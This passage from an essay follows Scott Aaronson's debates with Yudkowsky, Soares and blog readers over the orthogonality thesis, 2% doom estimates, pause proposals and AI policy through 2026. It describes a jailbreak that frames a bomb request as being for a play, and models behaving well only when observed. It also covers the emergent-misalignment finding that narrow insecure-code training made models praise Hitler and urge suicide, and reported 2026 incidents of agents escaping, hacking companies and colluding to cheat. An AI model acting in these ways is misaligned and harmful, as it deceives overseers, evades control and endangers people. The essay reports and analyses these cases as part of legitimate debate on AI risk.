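He also said that a paperclip maximizer might think about its own goal at length and still keep it. In his terms, there are "multiple fixpoints of reflection". A fixpoint is a set of values that a mind still endorses after examining them. Suppose the machine considers whether to start caring about people. It would judge the change by its existing standard, the number of paperclips. If it cared about people it would make fewer, so it decides against the change. A kind person who considered becoming cruel would refuse for the same sort of reason.

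This is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine to adopt moral goals by studying moral philosophy. The machine can learn everything we believe about right and wrong without finding any reason to make fewer paperclips. But the argument assumes that the machine's goal is already fixed and clear when it begins to reflect. It applies less well to a mind with vague or conflicting goals, the kind Aaronson expected.

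Aaronson replied that he had never denied that paperclip-maximizing superintelligences are possible. If the thesis claimed only that, he was "fully on board with it". His own claim was about the minds we are likely to design. He expected these to resemble GPT, learning about the world and what they ought to do in it "as part of the same package".

Aaronson's evidence all came from humans, but he asked where else it could come from as long as he was just introspecting and blogging. He said he was "a few orders of magnitude more pessimistic" than Yudkowsky about learning anything about future AIs that way. This fits his general demand for data or a mathematical theory.

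Dankane asked why Aaronson was confident that AIs would turn out to have humanlike values if sitting and thinking can teach us so little. Aaronson replied that he was far from confident, and that his uncertain analogies only lowered the probability of doom to a point where he couldn't compare it with the probability that AI would save the world. Dankane was not satisfied. Aaronson had put the chance of AI playing a central part in our extinction at about 2%, and nothing he had said about humans seemed to Dankane strong enough to justify that figure.

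Dankane was right about this. Doubts about armchair reasoning are a good objection to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, but they count equally against Aaronson's optimism. They support a wide range of probabilities, and someone who has no idea what a superintelligence would want has good reason to be nervous about building one.

### Random goals in a thousand dimensions

Later that month, in the comments on Aaronson's *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), a reader named Daroc Alden offered a geometric argument for expecting bad goals. Alden said that goals can differ in many ways, so the space of goals has many dimensions. The goals we could accept form a cone around the one we would consider best, and most directions in a high-dimensional space are nowhere near that cone. Alden gave no figures, but they are easy to work out for 1,000 dimensions.

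1. Represent each goal as an arrow of length 1, with one dimension for each thing a mind might care about. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how well the goals agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposed.
2. Let our own goal point along the first axis. The cosine between it and any other arrow is then just that arrow's first coordinate.
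3. The squares of an arrow's coordinates add up to 1. If its direction is random, no coordinate is special, so in *n* dimensions each square averages 1/*n*. The typical size of a coordinate is therefore about 1/√*n*.
4. For *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees.

So a random goal is almost unrelated to ours. If we could accept any goal within 60 degrees of our own, fewer than one random goal in 10^60 would qualify. Alden thought of many alignment proposals as ruling out half of the possible goals by excluding some bad behavior. At that rate we would need about 200 successful proposals, each ruling out half of the goals the others leave.

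The same calculation also bears on Aaronson's thesis. Fewer than one random goal in ten million comes within 80 degrees of ours, though 80 degrees sounds hardly better than 88. If AIs' goals reliably came that close, it would be strong evidence that something was moving them toward ours. That still might not save us, because the cosine of 80 degrees is only 0.17. An AI could care about us that much and far more about other things.

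All of this depends on the goals being random, and training doesn't pick goals at random. Companies train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing and then train them further to be helpful. Aaronson made a similar point in reply to someone else in the thread. When he thought concretely about GPT-4 and its plausible successors, rather than the "space of all possible intelligences", AI seemed about as likely to save us as to destroy us. Alden had partly allowed for the effect of training, since the argument was about what happens if nobody tries to restrict the goals.

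Another commenter, CB, said that people have the same problem with each other. As an Orthodox Christian, he found many of Aaronson's positions well outside his cone of acceptable goals. Humans mostly manage to live together anyway, although it helps that no one is vastly more powerful than everyone else.

Yudkowsky's better argument is that an AI's goals could be far from random and still be fatal. In Aaronson's transcript *Will AI Destroy Us?* (2023), Yudkowsky compared training to natural selection. Evolution selected our ancestors only for how well they reproduced, but people don't want as many descendants as possible. They want a variety of things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex, which contraception now lets them have without reproducing. In the same way, an AI could end up wanting things that went along with our approval during training but no longer do so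 later.

### Knowing what we want and caring about it

By then companies were using human ratings to train chatbots, rewarding answers that people liked. Aaronson said that this gave GPT at least "a semblance of morality". Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had never claimed otherwise. He thought a smart enough machine could work out what makes a person press the thumbs-up button, because that is a question of fact, but he didn't think this would make the machine care.

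Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who took part in the same discussion, thought the ease of tricking GPT-4 into breaking its rules showed that it hadn't really absorbed them. For example, it would refuse to explain how to build a bomb, then help if the user said it was for a play. Yudkowsky expected companies to fix this, since the machine was failing out of stupidity. He worried about an AI that understands perfectly what its operators want and gives it to them whenever they are looking. He questioned whether rewarding it for that would also make it do what they want when they can't see.

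Aaronson considered this an open question. He said that how well a system generalizes beyond the situations it was trained on is one of the great unsolved problems of machine learning, and that he was working on it. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is more about this problem than about the space of possible minds. Both think that a superintelligence would understand human morality, but Aaronson doesn't share Yudkowsky's confidence that training won't make it care.

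### The evil vector

Jan Betley and colleagues published some evidence in early 2025. They gave language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, additional training on the narrow task of writing code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the models about unrelated subjects.

In *The Evil Vector* (March 2025), Aaronson wrote that the models praised Hitler, urged users to kill themselves and argued that AIs should rule the world. He thought they had learned to "be performatively evil in general", as if the training had shifted them along a single line inside the model that runs from good to evil. The researchers had asked AI experts beforehand how surprising various results would be, without revealing which one was real, and the experts said this one would be extremely surprising.

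The size of the effect varies widely. According to jeakwon's *Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post on the experiments, up to 50% of the responses were misaligned. But the highest rates come from questions the researchers selected, and for a Qwen model the rate was only about 5%. In a later replication with Qwen, it was 6%. The apparent purpose of the code also mattered. When users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, the models did not become misaligned.

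Yudkowsky tweeted that he wouldn't have predicted the result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. The result could be good news, even though the chatbot praised Hitler, because if bad code and Nazism are connected inside the model, good qualities are probably connected too. Training an AI to behave well in one respect might then improve it in many others.

This also weakens the geometric argument. Alden's calculation treats each of the thousand dimensions as independent, so an AI has a thousand separate chances to get something wrong. If a model's values mostly vary together along one dimension, a developer has far fewer things to get right.

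It gives less support to the Pretty Large Angle Thesis, which is about the angle between goodness and intelligence, because the experiments are about how good qualities relate to each other. They suggest that intelligence and goals can be separated rather easily. Aaronson had expected it to take real effort to give a capable mind terrible goals, but here some bad code was enough. Qureshi, writing up a podcast interview with Owain Evans, whose team did the research, describes the changes to the training data as relatively tiny. Afterwards the models could still write code and hold a conversation, but one wrote a story about going back in time to kill Einstein in his crib.

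It isn't clear that these models had goals in the relevant sense. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi describes their behavior as stereotypical evil, with the models saying whatever would sound worst at that moment and following no strategy. An AI that was seriously planning to take over would be unlikely to start by recommending Hitler. The results show that a model trained on human writing has a concept of evil and can easily start acting it out, but not which values a much more capable system would keep when it had something to gain.

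Yudkowsky and Soares make about the same distinction. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on their book's website, calls the finding a positive update, "albeit a minor one". They take it as a sign that, before AI becomes dangerously capable, relatively weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected.

### The debate with Soares

Aaronson hadn't made up his mind either. At the end of May 2025, he announced that he would debate the orthogonality thesis with Soares at LessOnline, a rationalist blogging conference in Berkeley. He wrote that he still didn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". The day before the debate, he told a reader that the thesis, applied to humans, means a PhD doesn't make you any less likely to become a Nazi. He remained skeptical of the thesis's strong forms,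 but called the issue a huge question without an obvious answer.

The reader, matt, thought the thesis was wrong for another reason. Making paperclips and curing diseases both require industry and materials science research, so two AIs with very different goals would both bring about much of what we call progress. Aaronson answered that this doesn't contradict orthogonality. It sounded to him like "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal leads to the same intermediate steps, which is a central part of the case for doom. An AI that cures diseases because it cares about us and one that does so because it needs healthy workers for its paperclip factories could look the same for years, until the second one had robots to replace them.

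## From the 2023 shutdown proposals to the 2025 book

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows which of those two machines they are building. In March 2023, during his year at OpenAI, Aaronson favored continuing the research "with extreme caution". He estimated around a 2% chance that AI would wipe out humanity and about the same chance that it would save humanity.

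### What the 2% measured

Before Aaronson gave 2% as an estimate of the danger, he had written that his "Faust parameter" might be as high as 0.02. This is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took that number as his estimate of the danger, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why it was only 2%.

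A Faust parameter is the highest risk from AI that someone would accept, which may be far below the actual risk. A person who would accept a 2% risk but thinks the real risk is 50% should want to stop AI immediately. The comparison to Faust is also a little generous, since he risked only his own soul and not other people's lives.

Aaronson replied that the answer depends on the question. As in 2022, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. He wrote that AI would be involved somehow, but perhaps only in the way that Facebook's recommendation algorithm was involved in Donald Trump's 2016 victory. If civilization collapsed, he added, the survivors could still disagree about how much AI had contributed.

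Aaronson's 2% was only for the chance that the race to build generative AI would "play a central causal role in the extinction of humanity". That excludes disasters that leave survivors and those in which AI is a minor cause. Because the figure also covers people using AI to kill everyone, his probability for doom in Yudkowsky's sense must have been below 2%.

Aaronson gave "a similar probability, maybe even a higher one" to the same race playing a central role in saving humanity. He didn't explain how, but he saw many other dangers that AI could save humanity from. Later that month he wrote that he could imagine a story that began with GPT-5 and ended with the sudden death of his children. He could just as easily imagine one in which GPT-5 led to the world's rescue from "various natural stupidities". He didn't see why the first was obviously a thousand or a million times more likely.

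### Six months or indefinitely

He was responding to two proposals. The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to force them to if they refused. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks on AI output, which was Aaronson's own project at OpenAI. The signers included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Nate Soares.

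Yudkowsky didn't sign. In his TIME article, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long. He wanted governments to:

- ban large new training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries
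- shut down all the large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold
- cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap as algorithms improve
- "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that never signed the agreement
- treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange

Many people took the last two points as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky answered in an addendum that he had meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other country's retaliation. He supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He also thought countries should announce in advance what they would attack, because vagueness about this had helped start both world wars. He admitted that striking a country outside the treaty would be extraordinary, but pointed out that Israel had bombed Iraq's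 unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. He didn't expect anyone to adopt the plan, and wrote, "I expect that we all die."

### Aaronson's four questions

Aaronson asked the letter's signers four questions. He thought the Orthodox could easily answer all of them, and he supplied their answers himself.

| Aaronson's question | The answer he gave for the Orthodox |
| --- | --- |
| Would your reasoning also have paused the printing press, radio, airplanes and the Internet? | AI is different, because it could become to us as we are to orangutans. |
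| Why six months, rather than six weeks or six years? | Six months is far too short, but it is better than nothing. |
| How would we ever know that it was safe to resume? | We must understand our AIs well enough to explain mathematically why they won't do anything bad. |
| Were you ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about last week? | GPT-4 is extremely impressive, which is why it is terrifying. |

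Aaronson was confused by people who signed the letter while still belittling GPT and scoffing at predictions of an apocalypse. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he asked, shouldn't we build a smarter one as quickly as possible? He also didn't understand why the proposed pause was six months long until a colleague who had signed explained that academics had been writing papers about the safety of ChatGPT when GPT-4 made their work obsolete. Aaronson concluded that six months might not save civilization but was just long enough to get a paper into a conference.

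The letter's signers had a better answer to the first question than he allowed. Their footnotes list technologies that society has held back: human cloning, genetic changes that children would inherit, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. These are closer comparisons than the printing press.

A commenter, Alexis Hunt, answered all four questions without relying on doom. Hunt proposed an 18-month pause, long enough for governments to write rules but too short for them to delay indefinitely. Work could resume once the rules covered the known dangers. Hunt had not ridiculed GPT. Hunt's position is at least as coherent as the Orthodox one, and its condition for resuming is much easier to meet. The Orthodox condition requires a definition of "anything bad", which Yudkowsky passed over quickly in his 2013 talk at MIT.

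Aaronson considered the Orthodox view consistent, with conclusions that "follow neatly from premises", but he didn't accept the premises. He thought the story leading from training GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 to the death of all carbon-based life still had too many gaps. OpenAI has since released both models without such a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view because he had not said that either model would be the fatal one.

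### Is a 2% risk enough?

One of Aaronson's readers, Pat, pointed out that even odds of doom would be enough to justify Yudkowsky's plan, so doom didn't need to be a thousand times likelier than a good outcome. By the same reasoning, even a small chance that AI kills everyone seems to justify a pause, since a 2% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

Aaronson's own numbers support this, at least for a short pause. Suppose that AI has a 2% chance of causing our extinction and a 2% chance of preventing it, and that the disasters it might prevent are equally likely to occur at any time in the next century.

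1. A six-month pause delays AI's help by 1/200 of a century. This loses about 1/200 of the 2% chance of being saved, or 0.01 percentage points.
2. Counting only extinction, the pause breaks even if it lowers the risk from AI from 2% to 1.99%.
3. A 30-year shutdown loses about 0.6 percentage points, so it has to lower the risk to 1.4%.

This makes a pause look worthwhile if it lowers the risk at all. Several readers doubted it would. One said a moratorium in the US would give China a six-month head start, although the letter had asked all the important developers to pause. Another imagined a congressional committee trying to learn how GPT works and turning the question into a partisan fight. If the pause let a less careful developer catch up, it could easily raise the risk by more than 0.01 points.

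The calculation also covers only extinction. It leaves out the medicines that a 30-year shutdown might prevent AI from finding and the chance of a war to enforce the ban. Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain can ignore these drawbacks, but they matter a great deal if the probability of doom is 2%. Aaronson could therefore consistently support a short pause and still reject Yudkowsky's plan.

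A 2% risk isn't tiny, since people buy insurance against much smaller ones. That distinguishes this kind of reasoning from Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice, though some critics compare the two. Aaronson's stronger objection was that nobody had told him what the pause would accomplish or when it would end.

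Aaronson said that "one actual major human tragedy" caused by a generative AI model might change his mind, and he could imagine AI eventually needing the same safeguards as nuclear weapons. Hunt thought he was paying too much attention to tragedies and not enough to statistics, since AI might do most of its damage in ways that nobody could trace to a single event. Yudkowsky's argument poses a more basic problem for this test, because we can't wait for a tragedy to warn us if the first serious failure kills everyone. The test makes sense only if smaller disasters come first, as Aaronson's slow takeoff would lead us to expect.

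In May 2023 Aaronson signed a much weaker statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence calls for making it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center listed him among the AI scientists who signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, and their companies continued to build more powerful AI.

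### Giving Yudkowsky credit

After reading a draft of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Aaronson told his readers that Yudkowsky had foreseen much of what had happened in AI. In 2008, Aaronson had gone along with most computer scientists, who thought such worries "comically premature". He said AI had since become the greatest scientific surprise of his lifetime and had started to do things Yudkowsky had warned about decades earlier, such as lying to people in pursuit of a goal and cheating on the tests used to evaluate it. He added that the companies were racing each other, as Yudkowsky had predicted, and dropping their safety commitments when these got in the way.

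A commenter was inclined to distrust Yudkowsky for putting the probability that Covid leaked from a lab at 80%. Aaronson thought that was too high and put it at about 15%. But he said an honest person would have to admit that Yudkowsky had been prescient about AI, and he compared picking at Yudkowsky's mistakes to picking at what Churchill got wrong about German rearmament in the 1930s.

Other readers thought the mistakes were bigger than that. One said Yudkowsky had once been certain that superhuman AI only required the right code, not much data, which is nearly the opposite of how language models work. Another, who said they had attended DeepMind's annual retreats from 2014, remembered the founders predicting human-level AI within a decade and Yudkowsky expecting it even sooner. This reader compared him to an investor who always predicts a crash.

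Yudkowsky deserves credit for taking powerful AI seriously when most experts didn't, and for several of his predictions about how it would behave. The comparison with Churchill goes too far if it also covers doom. The war proved Churchill right, but doom hasn't happened, and nobody would be left to credit Yudkowsky if it did.

Aaronson wasn't convinced of doom either, and still had doubts about orthogonality and nanobots. When the mathematician John Baez joked that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's a Nonnegligible Chance That Everyone Dies* wouldn't sell, Aaronson replied, "You or I could write that book!"

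Aaronson gave no new figure to replace the 2%. But he wrote that people who agreed with only a quarter of the book would probably still decide that governments should be more cautious about AI, and that citizens should pressure them if they weren't. He wanted everyone on Earth who cares about the future to read the book.

### Safety plans and a worldwide ban

A reader named Nick Drozd asked what "more cautious" meant. The only concrete proposal he had heard was "nuclear strikes on datacenters", the misreading that Yudkowsky had tried to correct two years earlier. Aaronson answered that there were many useful proposals "short of airstrikes". He mentioned SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. As Aaronson described it, the bill would have:

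- made AI companies disclose their safety plans
- protected whistleblowers
- required companies to guard their models against espionage
- made them liable for damage caused by models that cost more than about $100 million to train

He called these "bare-minimum, no-brainer proposals" and wanted something like them nationwide, along with more alignment research. In 2008 he had asked what anyone was supposed to do about AI. By 2025 people could ask for concrete measures, and they no longer needed "convoluted causal chains" to see how those measures might help.

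Yudkowsky and Soares want far more, and in the book they call for an international treaty that would move all chips capable of training or running more powerful AI to places where several countries could monitor them. They suggest a low limit, making it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without supervision. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient, since better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. If a country built a dangerous data center anyway, they would have other countries destroy it by force as a last resort.

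SB 1047 would have let a company keep building superintelligence as long as it filed a safety plan. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody knows how to write a plan that works, the bill would barely have changed the outcome. Drozd reminded Aaronson of his own earlier remark that the bill "does remarkably little". Another reader asked how a US law would stop Russia or China, since the book's title includes the word "anyone". Aaronson replied to Drozd that the bill would only have been a first step, and that rules on reporting, security and liability would leave governments better prepared when AI began to transform civilization. That is a good reason to pass the bill, but it leaves open what the later steps should be, and someone who agrees with even a quarter of the book should probably want to know.

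Drozd also doubted that a ban could work. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a sophisticated model cheaply, which suggested to him that AI would spread beyond anyone's control. Aaronson thought people had exaggerated this achievement, because the reported cost left out much of the spending on chips and the company had built on the work of more advanced labs. If he is right, governments may have more time to control the chips than Drozd thought.

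There may not be time for many first steps, though. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says it would be moderately surprising if such AI were still two decades away.

In October 2025 supporters of a ban issued a shorter demand, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It would ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It is unclear whether Aaronson signed. The statement answers one of his questions from 2023, about when it would be safe to resume, but it doesn't specify how many scientists have to agree.

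### In 2026

Aaronson continued to give Yudkowsky and Soares a hearing. In February, Aaronson (2026) announced that he would host Soares at the University of Texas at Austin the next day for a short talk about the book and a Q&A that he was sure would be "extremely lively". When he had invited Yudkowsky to MIT in 2013, Yudkowsky spoke about Löb's theorem and did not mention the end of the world.

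That summer brought some of the warning signs Aaronson had said he was waiting for. In *One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien recount that AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Large groups of agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These events are much closer than the Epoch experiment to what Aaronson had told Filan would worry him.

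In September Aaronson recalled how skeptics used to respond to the idea of a superintelligence bursting out of some hacker's basement. They said that if AI were ever going to take over, we would first see plenty of warning signs, such as agents escaping and conspiring to hack websites. Aaronson described his new position as the skeptical position of 2006, honestly updated. As quoted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026), it consists mainly of the letter A repeated more than a hundred times.

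Aaronson thought the Singularity had already started but was "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still had to unload the dishwasher. To test this, he imagined sending the past few weeks' news back twenty years and asked whether his younger self would have called it the beginning of a Singularity. This is a good way to avoid raising the standard as AI improves. But it tests whether AI has become as powerful as Yudkowsky predicted, and an AI that powerful could still be safe.

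The following month, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in Aaronson's field. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is intractable to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. A computer had checked the proof, but Aaronson wrote on *Shtetl-Optimized* that apparently no human understood it yet. In 2023 he had suggested using famous open problems to measure when AI was becoming dangerous. AI was now solving them, but nobody had agreed beforehand on which one should make us stop.

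By then people inside the industry were also asking to slow down. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training runs. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

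The policies Aaronson named in 2025 are much closer to Amodei's than to the book's, since Amodei also opposes a general pause. But Amodei proposes a waiting period, and SB 1047, as Aaronson described it, had none. Amodei's waiting period would do better on Aaronson's four questions than the 2023 letter did, because it targets AI that builds AI and has a clear end. Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought the six-month pause it requested was too little, and Amodei's wait would last at most three months.
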